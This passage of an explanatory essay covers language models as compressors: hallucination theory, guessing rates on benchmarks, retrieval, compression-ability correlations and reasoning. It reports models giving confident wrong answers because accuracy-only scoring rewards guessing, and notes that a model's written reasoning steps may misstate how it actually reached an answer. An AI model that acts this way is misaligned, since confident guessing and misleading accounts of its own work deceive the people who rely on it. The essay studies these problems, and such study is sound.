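Good prediction reduced the answer's size almost fourteenfold. Rewriting the answer briefly then roughly halved its compressed size, so allowing the wording to change reduced the size by a much smaller factor than prediction did.

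In the last row's method, the small model, Claude Haiku, first tries to solve a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The sender transmits only the ten replies, because the receiver can run the same small model to recreate the questions. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku's revisions solved 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

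Haiku could make most of that improvement without the ten bits. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions, so that it received nothing from Opus. On grade-school math problems, Haiku corrected 19 percent of its failures alone, compared with 23 percent with Opus's help. On harder problems from a math competition, it corrected 11 percent alone and only 7 percent with help. The compressed size is tiny mainly because the receiver already had so much, including the problem and a model that could nearly solve it.

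Neither study comes close to a saving of 1,400 times beyond what prediction provides. A training corpus allows two further savings, because a model can leave out most of the details in each document and store only one copy of facts that many documents share. In an invented example, an article of 3,000 characters takes about 1,800 bits to record exactly at 0.6 bits per character. If readers only ever ask about five of its facts, at 10 bits each, storing those facts takes 50 bits, a saving of 36 times. If forty articles report the same five facts, the saving is 1,440 times, and every answer can still be right. Accepting 10 percent wrong answers would multiply the saving by only another 1.2.

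### Why a confident error can take the least memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that runs out of memory makes confident false statements, when it could forget some facts and answer "I don't know." The paper treats recall as the task of recognizing true statements. Out of an enormous number of plausible statements, a small random set are facts. The model receives a statement and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is one of them.

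Guo and Li proved that the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of disagreement used in requential coding, between the scores that facts receive and the scores that false statements receive. If a model accepts every fact but also wrongly accepts a share e of false statements, the minimum is

log₂(1/e) bits per fact

This is about 6.6 bits if the model accepts 1 percent of false statements, and 10 bits if it accepts one in a thousand.

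We can see where the formula comes from by imagining a numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts 1 percent of all statements. A rule has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular fact, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting two particular facts. For n facts, we have to search through about 100ⁿ rules to find one that accepts them all. Recording that rule's number takes log₂(100ⁿ) bits, or about 6.6 bits per fact.

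In one of Guo and Li's experiments, the facts were 15,145 random 15-letter strings, out of 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings. Storing the list exactly takes about 58 bits per string. A model that may wrongly accept 1 percent of the other strings needs only 6.6 bits per string, about a ninth as much, but that 1 percent is more than 10¹⁹ strings.

Letting the model forget some facts saves less memory than letting it accept some false statements. If it may also forget 10 percent of the facts, the minimum falls only from 6.6 to 5.5 bits per fact. A model that must never accept a false statement has to identify exactly each statement it remembers, so with 6.6 bits per fact it could remember only about 12 percent of the facts. As the number of possible statements grows, the memory needed to avoid accepting any false one grows without limit, unless the model rejects everything.

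Guo and Li showed that a user can't filter out the false statements by score when a model makes the best use of its memory under the usual training loss. Such a model gives every fact the same high score, and gives each false statement either zero or that same high score. If it gave some false statements a middling score that no fact receives, it could score them zero instead with no extra memory, which would reduce its loss. The false statements that still score high are those that the stored bits can't separate from facts, so any cutoff that removes them removes the facts as well.

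The high confidence score of 0.99 can be accurate. If half the training examples are facts and the model accepts 1 percent of the false ones, about 99 percent of the examples it accepts are true. The score becomes misleading when people ask about false statements much more often than true ones.

The same formula gives the extra storage a model needs to say "I don't know". A birthday is one of 365 dates, so it takes 8.5 bits to store. But a model that accepts 1 percent of false statements will typically accept three or four dates for a person it has no information about. To answer "I don't know" for 99 percent of such people, it can accept only about one false date in 36,500, which takes 15.2 bits per fact. Of these, 8.5 bits give the date and 6.6 indicate whether the model has stored one. The bound of Wang and colleagues leaves out these 6.6 bits because it requires an answer to every question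 and doesn't count the storage needed to record which facts the model holds.

### Tests and assumptions

Guo and Li trained small transformers with about 8,800 to 33,000 weights to recognize their random strings. As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as the facts. The models' scores required only about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates the models reached. When the researchers put more emphasis on recognizing facts during training, the models accepted more false strings.

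In a second experiment, they adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, to recognize 10,000 numbers of 13 digits. Some versions learned random numbers and others learned real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The results were 14 to 22 percent above the minimum for both kinds. Pretraining made learning much faster but didn't measurably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors. They trained only a small set of added weights, which stored about 0.2 to 0.3 bits each, compared with 2 bits per weight in the models they trained from scratch. The memory available for a particular set of facts can therefore be much smaller than the model's size suggests.

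The theorem assumes that the facts are random, so the model can't infer any of them, and that they are a tiny share of all plausible statements. It counts every other statement as false, including true ones the model has never encountered. Real facts have patterns that help a model reject errors. For example, a model needs almost no memory to know that nobody was born on February 31. The experiments also trained models to judge statements, whereas a chatbot mostly has to produce them. The theorem shows that confident errors can take less memory than other kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how many of a chatbot's errors have this cause.

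### Guessing that training rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put more of the blame on training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Chiang's photocopier would have printed the same wrong number every time. The model evidently drew a new date at random on each attempt, which resembles Fortnow's added randomness more than a fixed defect in a compressed file.

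The first part of the argument concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of observations that occurred only once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text will belong to people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model imitates text that states birthdays, so it states dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

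Kalai and colleagues proved that this holds approximately for any base model whose probabilities are well calibrated. Unlike Guo and Li's theorem, their result doesn't depend on limited memory. A model that remembered its entire training text would still make these errors, because the text doesn't contain the missing facts.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the errors persist after developers train a model to be a helpful assistant because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points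 and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, but it avoids errors by storing every question and answer exactly. Guo and Li's result applies to models without enough memory to do that.

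Memory and guessing don't explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", an error unrelated to missing facts, while a related model that went through the letters one by one got it right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Such models have some usable information about their own uncertainty, unlike Guo and Li's ideal model, which gives errors and facts identical scores.

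### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures factual recall and guessing separately. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

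In late 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Yet GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, so a model can store many facts and still guess often.

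On the benchmark's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gave about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Opus about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus answered slightly more questions correctly but made more than three times as many errors.

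A comparison of two OpenAI models also suggests that models guess largely because of their training. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose only modestly. If a lack of memory had forced most of the earlier model's guesses, we would expect such a large drop in guessing to come with a large gain in knowledge or many more refusals of questions the model could have answered. The modest rise in accuracy suggests that neither happened, so OpenAI must have mainly changed what its model does when it lacks an answer.

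These results support Kalai and colleagues' view that much guessing is avoidable. Scoring has also moved in the direction they wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now assigns 10 percent of the firm's overall index to accuracy on these questions and 5 percent to avoiding hallucinations. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the firm attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

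Capacity still limits how many questions a model can answer correctly. The highest accuracy on the benchmark's page was 68 percent, for Claude Fable 5.1. A model can reduce its errors by answering "I don't know" instead, but that doesn't raise its accuracy. Some of the facts it missed may have been absent from its training text, and others may have been too rare to be worth storing, but the scores don't distinguish between the two.

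A model may need more memory to hallucinate less. In Guo and Li's idealized setting, reducing wrong guesses from 59 to 4 percent of unknown questions takes log₂(59/4), or about 3.9, more bits per fact. A model without that memory has to reject some facts it has stored. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the questions Gemini 4 Argon declined it would have answered correctly.

### Looking facts up

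Chiang ended his essay by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. One answer is to give the model access to the original. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on those passages as well as on its weights.

Retrieval relaxes the memory limit because the facts no longer have to be in the weights. Ordinary text carries 2.7 bits per token, so a retrieved passage of 500 tokens supplies about 1,350 bits that the model could not have predicted, roughly a hundred times what it would need to store one birthday reliably. The documents can stay on disk, and the model processes only the few passages a question requires. Retrieval also makes it easier to decline when an answer is missing, since a search that finds nothing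 is evidence that the model should not answer.

A model still needs enough knowledge in its weights to find the right passage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

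A model can answer wrongly even when a search finds the right passage. Wang and colleagues compare a long prompt to a small memory, in which many facts compete for limited attention, so a model may overlook or confuse some of them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards any model for guessing, and this still applies when the search fails.

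## Whether better compression means greater ability

A search can supply a model with facts, but the model still has to be able to use them. Many researchers think this ability comes from compression, because recording text in fewer bits requires discovering how language works and how the things it describes behave. Others think models mostly recombine pieces of what they have stored.

### Hutter's argument

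Marcus Hutter, who sponsors the prize for compressing Wikipedia, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, he reasons that better compression means better prediction, and that an agent has to predict well to act well. His example is a string of 1,000 digits beginning 14159. A reader who recognizes the decimals of π can replace the whole string with a short program that also produces the digits that follow, while one who takes them for random needs about 3.3 bits to record each digit and can't predict the next.

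Hutter makes the same point about text by removing twelve words from a Wikipedia passage on HTML and XML. A program that only matches strings can fill a few gaps, such as "character" before "entity", because the same words appear together nearby. A reader of English can also supply "two" by counting the items in the list that follows. Only someone who knows markup languages is likely to fill in "attribute values". Each kind of knowledge makes some of the words more predictable, which shortens the compressed text.

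This shows that understanding helps compression, but not that every gain in compression comes from understanding. The contest provides counterexamples. The winning program, fx2-cmix, labels parts of speech and strips word endings, which falls short of understanding the encyclopedia text it compresses. Fraser lists as one of the contest's negative lessons that deep semantic understanding makes the model more complex. Such knowledge helps only if it saves more space than it takes up, and one gigabyte of text may be too little for that.

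Hutter doesn't claim that prediction is sufficient for intelligence either. His theory combines it with a method for choosing the actions that best serve the agent's goals. Someone who knows the rules of chess, for example, can predict exactly what each move does to the board and still choose bad moves.

### Sutskever's argument

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used compression to explain why training on one kind of data helps with another. *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes the talk. A model learns to predict web text, but its users want it to answer questions or write programs, and it isn't obvious why learning to predict text should help with those tasks.

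Sutskever considers two data sets, X and Y, and an excellent compressor. Compressing them together should take no more space than compressing them separately, because the compressor can use patterns from one to shorten the other:

shared structure = size of X alone + size of Y alone − size of X and Y together

Suppose a medical textbook compresses to 1,000 KB and a collection of exam questions with answers to 50 KB, but the two compressed together take 1,030 KB. The 20 KB saved is information they share. Similarly, a model that compresses the text of the web well has already learned whatever that text shares with a task users care about.

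The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. No other compressor can beat the ideal one by more than the length of its own program, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Sutskever suggests that training a neural network approximates the ideal compressor in practice, since a network is a kind of small computer and training searches through the programs it could run. On this view, larger networks work better because they come closer to the ideal.

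The theory guarantees that an ideal compressor would extract all the help X can give, but not that X helps at all. Random data, for example, wouldn't. For evidence, Sutskever described a 2020 experiment in which OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next pixel of an image. When a model predicted pixels better, a simple formula could also identify the objects in pictures more accurately from the model's internal activity. The best models reached 99 percent accuracy on a set of small images but fell short of the leading methods of the time on a harder set. Sutskever acknowledged that the theory doesn't explain why such a simple formula works.

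Large differences in ability can also have little effect on average code length. Suppose a test consists of four-option questions that each take 180 bits to encode. A model that goes from guessing to answering every question correctly saves two bits per question, or about 1 percent of the total. Most of the other bits encode the particular wording of the questions.

Real models are also far from the ideal. Ilya Sutskever said in a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

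### Kambhampati's approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks language models perform "approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds something similar from many examples, word by word, instead of returning an exact stored record as a database does. A correct answer may therefore come from a close match in the training text without any reasoning.

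Kambhampati's group tested this with planning problems about stacking blocks. In a post for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati reported that GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of them and asked whether it was planning or just retrieving better than earlier models. The group then renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic the same. A model that was planning should have done equally well, but GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved nearly all the original problems and about half of the renamed ones.

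Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati believes these models still work by approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text extends the prompt with words that make a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling to oneself can help a person remember something. His group found in 2025 that replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't reduce a model's accuracy on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that even strings of dots could replace readable steps.

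These experiments are better evidence about the written steps than about the calculation inside the model. A model could compute an answer by a sound method and write a misleading account of it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also objects that some well-known failures that Apple researchers reported in reasoning models came from a quirk of training that newer models no longer have.

The limits on storage also restrict how much a model can do by retrieving stored answers. There are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and a table of all the sums would take about 18 GB. Llama 3 8B could store at most about 3.6 GB, so a model of its size that adds such numbers reliably must use a more compact method. That method could be the one taught in schools or a collection of partial rules, each covering many cases. Kambhampati suspects that models usually learn something less general than the proper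 algorithm.

### Code length and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score better on benchmarks. They took 31 public models from nine developers and measured compressed length per character on three collections of recent text, each of roughly 100 million characters. They compared compression of web pages with scores on tests of knowledge and common sense, Python programs with coding tests, and mathematics papers with mathematics tests, using twelve benchmarks. They gave every model 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context would have improved compression without helping the models answer short benchmark questions.

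The correlation between code length and test scores was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fall in a perfectly straight line as code length rises. A straight line predicted the overall scores to within about 3 percentage points, which is no more than rewording the prompts can change them. The relation held for models with different tokens, designs and training data. Twelve of the 31 models specialized in code or mathematics and took only the tests in their own area, so the overall correlation is based on at most 19 models.

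Code length predicts ability best when the compressed text resembles the task. It was a much weaker guide when the two differed, as when web pages were used to predict mathematics scores or programs to predict general knowledge scores. The choice of text mattered even among the knowledge tests. When Huang and colleagues compressed textbooks instead of web pages, the correlation with scores on MMLU, whose questions come largely from exams and textbooks, strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93.

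Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. They attributed this partly to tests that covered only completing Python programs, and partly to the format of the answers. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 answers with no usable code on one test. After brief training on fewer than 5,000 examples, meant to teach format and no new skills, only one answer was empty.

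With this training, and with tests that also covered repairing and explaining programs in several languages, the correlation returned at −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score. This means that equal savings in code length multiply the score by equal factors, so if one saving raises it from 20 to 30, the next raises it from 30 to 45. A small improvement in compression therefore adds more to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. The evidence for this shape is less firm than the evidence for a correlation. Xuyang and colleagues report that the logarithmic fit has half the error of a straight line, but the errors may not be comparable because one fit predicts logarithms and the other predicts scores.

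### Measures that sound alike

Code length measures how well a model predicts a particular text, whereas the size of the weights limits how much the model can store. Two more recent measures of "compression" differ from both.

Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, wanted to know how much prediction a model delivers for the computation it uses. Despite its name, their measure has nothing to do with the storage capacity of the weights:

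score = (size of the text per token − code length per token + offset) / log₂(operations per token)

The offset is a constant, which they chose so that small and large models of the same series would get similar scores. It is −24 bits for their mixed collection of text. The table compares three base models, using compressed sizes derived from the measurements of Yuan and colleagues.

| Model | Text per token, in bits | Code length per token, in bits | Compressed size | Score |
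|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 2.82 | 8.6% | 0.178 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.8 | 2.87 | 8.5% | 0.205 |
| GLM-4 9B | 34.8 | 3.03 | 8.7% | 0.229 |

GLM-4 compresses the text slightly less than Llama does, yet it scores almost 30 percent higher. Its tokens are longer, so it processes the same text in fewer steps. Across models, the score's correlation with token length was above 0.98. That suits a measure of running costs, but it makes a high score little evidence of understanding.

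Yuan and colleagues also report that the score correlates with benchmark results when the language and subject match. On Chinese exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 52.0, Gemma 3 12B got 61.1 and Qwen3 8B got 83.4, and the score on Chinese text ranks them in the same order. But they took the highest benchmark results in the developers' own reports, which may reflect training that the compression measurements leave out.

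Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked at a model's internal activity, the vectors it calculates while reading. They estimated how much these vectors reveal about the current token and how much they reveal about the one that follows:

optimality = information about the following token / information about the current token

A model can compress by discarding distinctions that don't help it predict the next token. If its vectors for "big" and "large" become nearly identical, it loses information about which word it read but can predict what comes next about as well as before, so its optimality rises. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* compares this to the MP3 format, which discards sounds that people can't hear. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, the vectors at first gained information about both the current token and the next one.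 Later they lost information about the current token while keeping what helped predict the next. The version with 1 billion weights never reached this second stage.

Across 47 models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. This correlation is well below the one Huang and colleagues found for code length, though the models and tests were different. Information about the following token had almost no correlation with performance by itself (0.08), so the better models differed from the rest in keeping less other information. Optimality didn't predict how well models follow exact instructions, such as writing a required number of words (0.07).

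The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how much information the vectors contain about which of two answers people prefer. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answer in their data is often the more correct one. A model that can recognize a correct answer will tend to do well on tests, so this measure is partly a test of ability, which may explain why it predicts ability so well.

### From correlation to cause

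Larger models with more training do better at almost everything, so any two skills that improve with scale will correlate. But scale can't fully explain the results of Huang and colleagues, because then compression of any kind of text should predict coding scores about equally well. Compression of programs predicts them best, which suggests that both depend on what a model has learned about programs in particular. Even so, training on more code might improve both without either causing the other.

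Contaminated tests also weaken the relation, because a model that has trained on the questions scores higher without compressing new text any better. Huang and colleagues looked for contamination by averaging the probabilities of the 20 percent least likely tokens in each test question. Even these tokens tend to be fairly likely when a model has trained on the question. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared to have trained on questions from two mathematics benchmarks. They also scored above the line that fitted the other models, and the researchers left them out of the mathematics correlation. This was reasonable, but it means the published figure covers only models without this mismatch between score and compression.

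A better test of cause is to change one property of a model and leave the rest alone. Yuan and colleagues did this, for another purpose, by adjusting a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the probabilities of the most likely tokens and lowers the others, without changing how the tokens rank. A model that always picks its most probable token would therefore give the same answers. But for Qwen3 8B, the code length rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, or about 10 percent. Compression can evidently get worse without the model losing knowledge or skill.

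Most chatbots also undergo post-training, in which developers train a base model further on example conversations and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects the compression of ordinary text for Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion weights from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its score fell from 0.176 to 0.160. Since the tokens and the number of operations stayed the same, the formula can be turned around to give the code lengths:

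| Model | Code length per token, in bits | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS 36B, base | 2.61 | 7.9% |
| Seed-OSS 36B, after post-training | about 3.20 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 3.08 | 9.4% |

After post-training, Seed-OSS compressed ordinary text less well than a base model with a twelfth as many weights. This does not show that it had become the less able of the two. Its compression may have worsened partly because of overconfidence, as in the temperature experiment, and partly because its style shifted toward that of a chat assistant. Yuan and colleagues blame advanced reinforcement learning in particular, but their comparison covers post-training as a whole.

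ByteDance also released two versions of the base model, one trained partly on machine-written instructions and answers and one trained without them. The two scored almost the same on ordinary text (0.17628 and 0.17633), but the version trained with the instructions did better on some benchmarks.

Gains from reinforcement learning can be much larger. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate, had raised one model's accuracy on AIME mathematics competition problems from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Code length on web text is therefore a useful measure for base models but a poor one for the models most people use. Huang and colleagues restricted their study to base models for this reason.

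### Whether reasoning takes less room than facts

Reasoning might need far fewer weights than factual knowledge, because a method for solving equations applies to many problems, while knowing someone's birthday helps with only one question. Researchers have tested this by removing or simplifying weights and checking which abilities decline first.

In 2023, Tian Jin and colleagues found that removing more than 30 percent of a model's weights clearly damaged its recall of facts from training, but the model could still largely use information in the prompt after losing 60 to 70 percent. In 2025, Nan Zhang and colleagues similarly found that in compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the number of weights mattered much more for remembering facts than for reasoning.

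Jack Merullo and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, used a more selective method in 2025. They sorted the components of a model's weights by how strongly small changes to them affect predictions across many different texts. Components used across many texts have a large effect, while those used for only a few passages have a small one. Removing the components with small effects suppressed word-for-word recitation and damaged factual recall, but the model could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

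However, arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. This fits the suspicion that models do arithmetic partly with narrow rules that each cover a limited range of cases. Reasoning is evidently not a single ability stored in one compact part of the weights.

Results from small reasoning models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights on solutions written by the much larger R1, and published its results alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model from 2024.

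| Benchmark | DeepSeek's 1.5B model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 28.9% | 9.3% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 33.8% | 49.9% |

At 3.6 bits per weight, the small model can hold less than 0.7 GB. It beat GPT-4o on mathematics but scored closer to chance on the four-option science questions, which require a lot of specialist knowledge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the small model started from one that Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics, and it learned from a teacher model with hundreds of times as many weights. It also writes long solutions, and this extra computation makes up for some of what it lacks in size.

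These studies show that models can lose many facts before they lose much reasoning, and that a narrow but impressive range of reasoning fits into a small file. None of them gives a figure for how many bits reasoning takes up.

### Ability without human examples

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and played against itself. Before each move, it used the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had ranked highest and who had won. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors.

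AlphaZero learned chess without any human text, so compression of human text can't explain its ability. The rules of chess and a training program fit in a small file, and together with the random seed they determine everything AlphaZero learned. Its millions of games therefore added almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The games were still very informative for a player unable to calculate all the consequences of the rules, which is why epiplexity includes a computing limit.

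AlphaZero compressed data that came from its own searches instead of from people. Its network learned to predict quickly what a search had taken many steps to find, and those predictions made the next search better.

Reinforcement learning gives language models a similar source of new data in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so ten million attempts would supply at most 1.25 MB of information beyond the tasks themselves, a tiny amount compared with what a model learns from text. A large gain in ability evidently doesn't require much new information in the weights.

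Mathematics is now the hardest test for any account based only on stored text. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models can't have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written it. It also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved that conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. A version of the new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, followed within a day.

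Models don't always use computer checking to find such proofs. In May 2026, another OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned as a person would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

In principle, the axioms of mathematics already contain every proof. A short program could list all valid proofs until it reached the right one, but it would never finish in practice. What such a program lacks is a way to tell which steps are promising, and learned regularities can supply it. If a model can recognize a correct solution, the average number of attempts it needs to find one depends on the code length of the solution under its own predictions:

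average attempts = 1 / probability of a correct solution = 2^(code length)

Suppose a proof requires 100 decisions in a row, each with only one correct option, and the model gives that option the same probability every time.

| Probability of the correct option | Code length of the 100 decisions | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 bits | about 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 15 bits | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.4 bits | about 3 |

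Better prediction can make an otherwise impossible search for a solution easy. The search depends on the code length of correct solutions, including ones nobody has written yet, and this can fall while the code length of web pages rises. This would explain how post-training can make a model better at mathematics and worse at compressing ordinary text.

A defender of compression can therefore reply that human text supplies the parts of a new proof, such as definitions, standard techniques and a sense of which technique suits which problem. A 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University supports this for the models of that time. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, the base models solved at least as many, so the training had mostly raised the probability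 of solutions that the base models could already produce.

Kambhampati's account is partly similar. He accepts the unit distance result and suggests that models absorb enough examples of mathematical steps to combine them into plausible solutions, which a check can then confirm or reject. But if retrieval includes assembling known steps into a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, it covers much of what people call reasoning. The remaining disagreement is about reliability. A model that relies on similar examples should fail more often as problems become less like its training examples, such as when they are longer or use unfamiliar names, whereas a model that has learned a general method should still solve them.
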